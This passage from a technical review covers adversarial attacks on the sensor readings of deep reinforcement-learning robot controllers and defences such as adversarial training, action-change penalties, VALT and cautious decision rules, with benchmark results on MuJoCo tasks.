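In the earlier worked example, the action is 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, the action stays within 0.14 of its true value, between 0.06 and 0.34. This range is exact for a linear actor. For a deep network, the computed range is wider than the true one because the method overestimates the range a little at each layer.

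Zhang and colleagues computed such limits for DDPG agents whose torques run from −1 to 1. They compared ordinary agents with agents trained under a penalty on changes in the action. The figures are L2 lengths, averaged over 50 episodes:

| Task | ε | Ordinary agent | Agent trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 3.97 | 0.18 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2.61 | 0.05 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
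| Reacher | 1.5 | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 2.48 | 0.17 |

The limits for the ordinary agents are not very informative. Hopper has three motors, so the largest change physically possible is about 3.46, and a limit of 2.61 rules out only the most extreme cases. The penalty lowers Hopper's limit to about a fiftieth of 2.61.

Even a tight limit on the action is a poor predictor of the return. The penalised Hopper agent had the lowest limit in the table, but the strongest attack still reduced its reward from 3,128 to 1,202. The penalised pendulum agent had the highest limit in its column and kept all 1,000 points. The limits are averages, so the Hopper agent may have been less stable in a few critical states. Small changes in torque at every step could also be enough to make it fall.

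The theorem behind the MAD attack connects changes in the action to lost value, but only when the distance between the original and changed action distributions is below about 0.01. For a PPO agent trained with the penalty on Hopper, Zhang and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.123 on the KL divergence between these distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is then at most 0.25. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would require a KL limit about 600 times smaller. The theorem also needs a limit that holds in every state, but 0.123 is an average.

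Certifying the return directly would require following the whole range of possible actions through the physics to a range of next states, then to a wider range of actions, and so on to the end of the episode. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues considered this impossible for most tasks. *RoAd-RL* notes that randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the observations, can give weaker, probabilistic guarantees under certain assumptions. These guarantees apply to the agent with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original.

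### One name for several attacks

In current work on agents, "FGSM" often means only a single step along a gradient, whatever the loss. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, the loss measures the gap between the agent's policy and a chosen target policy, so the effect of the attack depends on the target. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the name for an attack that changes the action from its usual value, in one version towards a harmful action that a separate adversary selects. The gradient for this attack passes only through the actor, and a one-step version needs a random start, as MAD does.

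*RoAd-RL* applies FGSM to DQN, PPO and SAC agents, in each case as a sign step that raises the "policy loss", but does not state what this loss is for SAC. If it is the loss that trains a SAC actor, it contains −Q, and raising it lowers the critic's estimate. The attack would then be close to a critic attack, and it would include the misleading state term unless the program held the critic's own observation fixed. If the loss uses only the actor's action probabilities, the attack does not use the critic. The 3 per cent that the spacecraft agent lost after one FGSM step could therefore be a result for either kind of attack.

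The type of step can also be unclear. *RoAd-RL* prints a formula containing a sign function but says that it uses L2 limits for continuous actions. A full sign step of size ε over n inputs has an L2 length of ε√n, which is greater than ε whenever there is more than one input. Huang and colleagues define their L2 version to have this same length. On HalfCheetah's 17 readings, their ε of 0.05 would allow an L2 length of 0.21, about four times what FGM_QAC allows at the same ε.

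*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* avoids part of the confusion by naming each attack after its objective, PGD (minQ) for SAC agents and PGD (minV) for PPO agents. To interpret an "FGSM" result on a continuous-control agent, a reader also needs to know the objective, the norm, and whether the critic still received the true observation.

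## Does training against these attacks make an agent robust?

Training against the critic attack has made some agents harder to disrupt and others easier. The effect depends largely on how strong the training attacks are. Whether an agent appears robust also depends on which attacks researchers test it with, because it can learn to resist one attack and remain vulnerable to others.

### The training loop

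Adversarial training runs the attack while the agent learns. With DDPG, the attack uses the current actor and critic to compute a perturbed observation ŝ at each step, the actor acts on ŝ, and both networks then update by the usual rules. The actor and the attack both depend on the critic, the actor to learn which torques are good and the attack to find bad ones, so an error in the critic affects both.

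In 2017 Pattanaik and colleagues applied this loop to DDPG agents that had already learned to control Hopper and HalfCheetah. They used budgets of 0.03 and 0.05 on readings scaled to between 0 and 1. They then changed the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass and friction, and ran 100 episodes at each setting with four random seeds. The agents trained under attack earned more reward than ordinary DDPG agents across a wide range of settings. Both kinds of agent had the same number of training steps, so the gain did not come from extra training.

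This is a different test from robustness to observation attacks, because a heavier robot responds differently to the same torques but its sensor readings are still accurate. The training may have helped because false readings push the robot into awkward postures, and an agent that learns to recover from them can also recover when its body is heavier than expected. Pattanaik and colleagues compare their method to robust control, which optimises the worst part of the range of possible returns. They suggest that a larger ε corresponds to a worse part, but leave the theory behind that link to future work. Their attack also followed the full gradient, including its misleading state term, so random noise of the same size might have given much of the same benefit.

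### Agents that became easier to attack

Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG agents by the same method, attacking either half or all of the training steps, and then tested them on false readings. They used five attacks: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa (a critic attack with a newly fitted critic) and a hybrid of the last two. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward under any of the five:

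| Task | Ordinary DDPG | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1487 → 142 | 1522 → 31 | 1082 → −52 |
| Hopper | 3302 → 606 | 2694 → 41 | 973 → 24 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 → 92 | 1000 → 39 | 1000 → 82 |
| Reacher | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.2 → −25.8 | −5.7 → −27.4 |
| Walker2D | 1870 → 790 | 1818 → 837 | 462 → 302 |

(A summary table in the paper repeats the ordinary agents' unattacked rewards for the half-attacked agents. The figures here come from the full results.)

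With half of the steps attacked, the agents became more fragile on Ant, Hopper and the pendulum, and stayed about the same on Reacher and Walker2D. The drop on Hopper, from 606 to 41, is far too large to be variation between episodes, and the drop on Ant is about three standard errors. Each figure is for the median agent of 11 training runs, so one unlucky run cannot explain the pattern either.

An unfamiliar test attack is only part of the explanation. Even under the critic attack, which was used in training, the half-attacked Hopper agent earned 1,789, compared with 2,504 for the ordinary one. The pendulum agent fell from 1,000 to 703, and the other three did not measurably improve. The Walker2D agent trained with every step attacked earned 462 on true readings and 809 under the critic attack, apparently because it had adapted to false readings.

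PPO agents did even worse. Those trained with half of their steps attacked failed to learn their tasks. Even without an attack, they earned 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2D and 234 on Humanoid, while ordinary PPO agents earned between 3,168 and 5,271. The attack used in training lowered V(ŝ), which is the wrong objective for an observation attack.

During training, a perturbed observation leads a robot to a bad action, which leads to a bad state, where the next attack begins. If the attack is too strong, the robot mostly collects data on falling over and has few examples of success to learn from. Image classifiers have this problem to a lesser degree, because a perturbed photograph of a cat still carries the label "cat", so the classifier learns something correct from each adversarial example.

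### How training can hide a weakness

The half-attacked Hopper agent kept 66 per cent of its reward under the critic attack but only 1.5 per cent under Robust Sarsa, with the same actor and budget in both tests. The budget therefore allowed false readings that removed nearly all of the agent's reward, but the attack using the agent's own critic did not find them.

Adversarial training can make the attack fail without making the agent robust, because it changes both the critic's gradient and the actor Jacobian. The agent may learn to act well on false readings, as intended. But the actor may also push its torques to their limits, or settle where the critic is flat or jagged. In these cases the gradient no longer guides the attack, so the training reward recovers even though the agent hasn't learned to handle the false readings that the attack now misses.

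A defence tested only with critic attacks may thus have done no more than spoil the critic's gradient. To rule this out, a tester needs attacks that fail for different reasons:

| Attack | What it relies on | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | Rarely hits a harmful direction |
| Critic attack | The agent's critic and J | Bad critic slopes, saturated torques |
| MAD | J | Saturated torques, harmless changes of action |
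| Robust Sarsa | A new critic and J | A poor fit, saturated torques |
| Learned adversary | Rewards from running the agent | Too little training |

The agent's score is then its lowest reward under any of the attacks. No attack can be dropped in advance. Robust Sarsa revealed the Hopper agent's weakness, but it was less effective than the ordinary critic attack against one of the defended Walker2D agents described below, which scored 2,224 under Robust Sarsa and 1,210 under the critic attack.

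If a critic attack does much less damage than attacks that don't use the agent's critic, the gradient it follows may no longer be informative. If it is the strongest attack tested, the gradient is evidently still informative.

### Penalising changes in the action

SA-DDPG, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, does not attack the robot during training at all. The actor acts on true readings, and the critic learns exactly as in ordinary DDPG. For each state in a training batch, the program searches the budget for the false reading that would change the action most, and the actor's loss includes a penalty for the size of that change:

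−Q(s, π(s)) + κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂,

averaged over the batch. The weight κ sets how much reward the actor may give up for steadiness. (The printed algorithm adds the penalty's gradient to the direction that raises Q, which would reward large changes. An implementation has to subtract it.)

The justification is the theorem behind the MAD attack, which reads in full:

max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ c · max over s and ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

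with c = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

D is the total variation distance. For a deterministic actor, D is 1, its maximum, whenever two actions differ at all, so the bound would be useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every action. The distance between the two noisy actions is then roughly proportional to ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂/σ, the quantity the penalty reduces. They give the constant as √(2/π), or about 0.8. On the 0-to-1 scale it is half that, but κ absorbs the factor of 2.

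The bound is a reason to use the penalty, but it guarantees little. It starts to be informative only when D falls below 0.01, which requires the action to change by less than 0.025σ. With σ = 0.1, the change must be less than 0.0025, a twentieth of the average certified limit for the penalised Hopper agent.

A simpler reason to expect the penalty to help is that it shrinks J in all directions, and every observation attack acts through J, whichever critic guides it. Adversarial training instead trains the actor to resist the directions obtained from one critic.

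A controller also needs J in order to respond to true readings. In the worked example, halving both of the actor's weights would halve the largest change an attacker can cause, from 0.1 to 0.05. But the unattacked action would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and Q would fall from 3.91 to 3.84, the same loss the attack caused. Training has to find weights that make the actor respond less to small errors while still choosing good torques.

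Zhang and colleagues solve the inner search in two ways. Five noisy gradient steps find a large change but may miss the largest. A convex relaxation, the method that Robust Sarsa uses for its penalty, gives a value that is certainly at least as large as the true maximum. Training starts with a million ordinary steps. The budget then rises from zero to its full size over half a million steps and stays there for another half million. Tested with the same five attacks, the agents earned:

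| Task | SA-DDPG, noisy gradient steps | SA-DDPG, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2186 → 2007 | 2254 → 1820 |
| Hopper | 3068 → 1609 | 3128 → 1202 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 → 423 | 1000 → 1000 |
| Reacher | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
| Walker2D | 3318 → 1210 | 4540 → 1986 |

Both versions beat the ordinary and the adversarially trained agents on all five tasks. On Ant, the lowest reward rose from 142 to about 2,000. The unattacked reward also rose on Ant and Walker2D, where the ordinary agents were weak. But protection was far from complete, and the Hopper agent trained with noisy gradient steps still lost almost half its reward. Zhang and colleagues chose κ for each task from four values, which may have slightly favoured their method.

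The five attacks did not include a learned adversary. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested one on PPO agents trained with the same kind of penalty. On Walker2D, an agent trained this way scored 4,875 without an attack, 2,775 under Robust Sarsa and 997 under PA-AD, a learned adversary that plans ahead. Small changes to the action at every step can still add up and make the agent fall if an adversary chooses them well.

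### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

Schott and colleagues return to adversarial training but vary the attack's strength from state to state, as their narrow-bridge example suggests. Their reward-preserving attack shrinks the perturbation in states where it would otherwise make success impossible.

The definition compares three returns from the same state and action. Let C be the best return achievable without an attack, and W the best return achievable against the strongest attack in the budget. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if a policy adapted to that attack can still achieve at least

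W + α(C − W).

At α = 1 the attack is not allowed to take anything away, and at α = 0 it can do anything within the budget. The condition applies to each state separately.

The choice of α also affects which route the agent learns to prefer. Suppose a short route is worth 100 without an attack and 40 under the strongest one, while a longer route is worth 90 and 60. With α = 0.6, the guaranteed values are 76 for the short route and 78 for the long one, so an agent that can rely only on these values takes the long route. With α = 0.7, they are 82 and 81, so it takes the short one. In general, the agent prefers the safer route when that route's advantage under attack is more than α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage without an attack, provided that the attacks push both values down to about their guaranteed levels.

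This effect disappears if the budget is so large that the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere. W is then the same for every route, so each guaranteed value is C rescaled in the same way, and the ranking of routes does not change. The agent can learn to cope with bad readings, but it gains no reason to avoid dangerous places. Schott and colleagues therefore calculate the floor with a moderate budget, although some of their attacks exceed it.

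In deep reinforcement learning, nobody can compute the best policy against every attack, so the practical version uses a slowly updated copy of the current agent instead. The two size-setting networks described earlier estimate the reward that copy would get. The permitted size therefore reflects what the agent can handle at that point in its training. The guarantee in the definition becomes an estimate, which fails if the networks are wrong.

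Schott and colleagues fine-tune their HalfCheetah agent against FGM_QAC with each way of choosing the attack's size, and present the results as curves:

| Size of the training attacks | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant | Robust mainly at the budget used in training |
| Uniformly random | Robust over a wider range |
| Reward-preserving, α from 0.3 to 0.7 | Strong over the whole range, best at α = 0.6 |

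The agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward than those trained with uniformly random attack sizes, both under attack and on true readings. At a few attack strengths, an agent trained for that strength did slightly better, but it did worse on true readings or under stronger attacks.

Training against constant-size attacks made the SAC agent robust, at least to attacks of that size. This contradicts the simplest reading of the 2020 experiments, that adversarial training with a critic attack does not work. Any of three differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. The later study used SAC instead of DDPG, its agent was already well trained when the attacks began, and the agent then had 30 million steps to adapt, 15 times the length of a whole DDPG run in the earlier study.

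The evidence for adjusting the attack size to each state is less clear. With a limit of 0.3, the method's exponential draws average about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for uniform draws over the same range. Some of the advantage may come from this mixture of many mild attacks and a few severe ones. Training with the same exponential distribution but a single limit for all states would show how much. The method also has three settings to tune, compared with one for the simpler methods, and the search for the best settings used the same task as the final comparison.

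The test attacks were also similar to those used in training. Schott and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with FGM_C, which moves the action in a random direction, and with purely random perturbations. All three attacks take a single step. An attack with many steps, a newly fitted critic or an adversary that plans ahead might find weaknesses that these miss, as happened with Hopper in 2020. The results also come from only one robot, HalfCheetah, which is a forgiving choice because its episodes do not end when it stumbles.

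### Wider tests of SAC agents

The June 2025 paper *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* covers four robots and a much harsher set of attacks: uniform noise, MAD, the critic attack, Robust Sarsa and four learned adversaries. It tests both versions of VALT, the one that computes its training attacks with gradients and the one that trains a network to produce them. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes of the median agent:

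| Task | Ordinary SAC | SAC with action penalty | VALT, gradient | VALT, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10985 → −51 | 6350 → 2026 | 6027 → 4647 | 5881 → 3584 |
| Hopper | 3199 → 2979 | 3237 → 2947 | 3297 → 3212 | 3228 → 2986 |
| Walker2D | 5866 → 337 | 5840 → 5180 | 5901 → 3442 | 5604 → 4981 |
| Ant | 6583 → −1953 | 6790 → 68 | 6332 → 1487 | 6719 → 2757 |

VALT was clearly the most robust method on HalfCheetah and Ant. On those two robots and Hopper, it also included the action penalty, so the table shows what VALT adds to the penalty. On Walker2D, VALT ran without the penalty and did slightly worse than the penalty alone. The ordinary SAC agent on Hopper hardly needed a defence, unlike the DDPG agent of 2020.

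On HalfCheetah, as on Ant, the critic attack was the strongest against gradient-based VALT. Robust Sarsa and all four learned adversaries did less damage, which is good evidence that the training did not merely make the critic's gradient less useful to an attacker.

In the same paper, SAC also trained against a learned PPO adversary, with the two taking turns. On HalfCheetah, this took 6 million steps, compared with 1 million for VALT. The stronger opponent did not make the agent more robust, and the agent's lowest reward was 1,823.

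### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

On HalfCheetah, VALT earned 45 per cent less reward than an ordinary SAC agent when both received true readings. But uniform noise within the same budget cut the ordinary agent's reward from 10,985 to 6,411, not far above the 5,900 that gradient-based VALT earned under the same noise. If real sensors have errors of that size, the defence reduces reward only slightly. On the other three robots, VALT reduced reward by at most about 4 per cent.

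Li and colleagues studied this cost in PPO agents in December 2025. They compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary, which they call ARPO, and with a milder method of their own, BAR-PPO. The lowest reward is over random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, a learned adversary and PA-AD:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | ARPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 → 79 | 2101 → 1001 | 3684 → 1340 |
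| Walker2D | 4662 → 336 | 2095 → 1270 | 4732 → 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 → −213 | 1412 → 1079 | 4837 → 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 → −3107 | 1709 → 1648 | 5024 → 2825 |

ARPO reduced the unattacked reward by between 32 and 72 per cent. Testing an agent against only one attack can be misleading. The ordinary Ant agent lost 13 per cent of its reward under the critic attack, finishing with 4,696 points, but fell to −3,107 under PA-AD.

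Li and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the way the agent learns. The strongest adversary lowers the value of every fragile policy, including those that lie between a poor robust policy and a good one. Gradient ascent then stops at the poor policy, because every small change makes performance under attack worse. In a small example, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

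BAR-PPO replaces the strongest adversary with one that maximises the KL divergence between the agent's actions on true and false readings, the same objective as MAD, and mixes in ordinary training. Without an attack, its reward matched or beat the ordinary agent's on Hopper and Walker2D, but was 4 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent lower on Ant.

The ARPO agents also had lower worst-case rewards than the BAR-PPO agents on all four robots, even though ARPO tries to maximise worst-case reward. This supports the explanation, because a conflict between the two goals would have left ARPO ahead on at least one goal. It also agrees with Schott and colleagues' finding that limiting the attack during training can produce a more robust agent.

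Li and colleagues argue that in most practical tasks one policy can be best both with and without an attacker. Their proof assumes the attacker can use only false readings that leave the optimal action unchanged. A robot's best torques usually change slightly with every reading, so very few false readings would meet this condition. When two states that need opposite torques can produce the same reading, any policy that hedges between them loses some reward even on true readings. Better training can reduce the total reward lost to robustness, but it can't eliminate this part of the loss.

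ARPO also shows why the percentage of reward lost is a poor measure of robustness. Its Ant agent lost less than 4 per cent under the worst attack, the smallest percentage loss of the three methods, because it earned so little even without an attack.

### Caution at the moment of decision

In November 2026 Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether robustness comes from training at all. On a grid, a continuous version of the grid and the cart-pole task, they trained two Q-functions using attacked episodes, one with the cautious targets of belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning and the other with PB-GT's ordinary targets. They then tested each Q-function with an ordinary rule for choosing actions and with a cautious rule that assumes the true state is the worst one possible.

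The test attackers were reinforcement-learning agents, each trained against a frozen defender. Some attackers could also see which states the defender still considered possible. The comparison on the simple grid covered 500 random seeds. In all three settings, most of the protection came from using the cautious rule when choosing actions. Cautious targets added a smaller gain on the simple grid and no measurable gain on the continuous one. Training on attacked data gave little protection without the cautious rule or cautious targets.

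The cautious rule requires the agent to search the possible states before every action, at 9 points on the continuous grid and 16 on cart-pole. It also gives up reward when nobody is attacking. Suppose the agent could be in either of two states. One action is worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while another is worth 4 in both. Under the rule, the agent picks the second action, so it gets 4 instead of 10 whenever it is in the first state.

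To apply the same rule, a DDPG or SAC agent would have to keep its critic after training and search over continuous torques as well as states. Alternatively, its actor can learn a cautious response to each reading in advance. VALT trains the actor this way, which may be why it gained a lot from training on perturbed readings while the Q-learning agents gained little.
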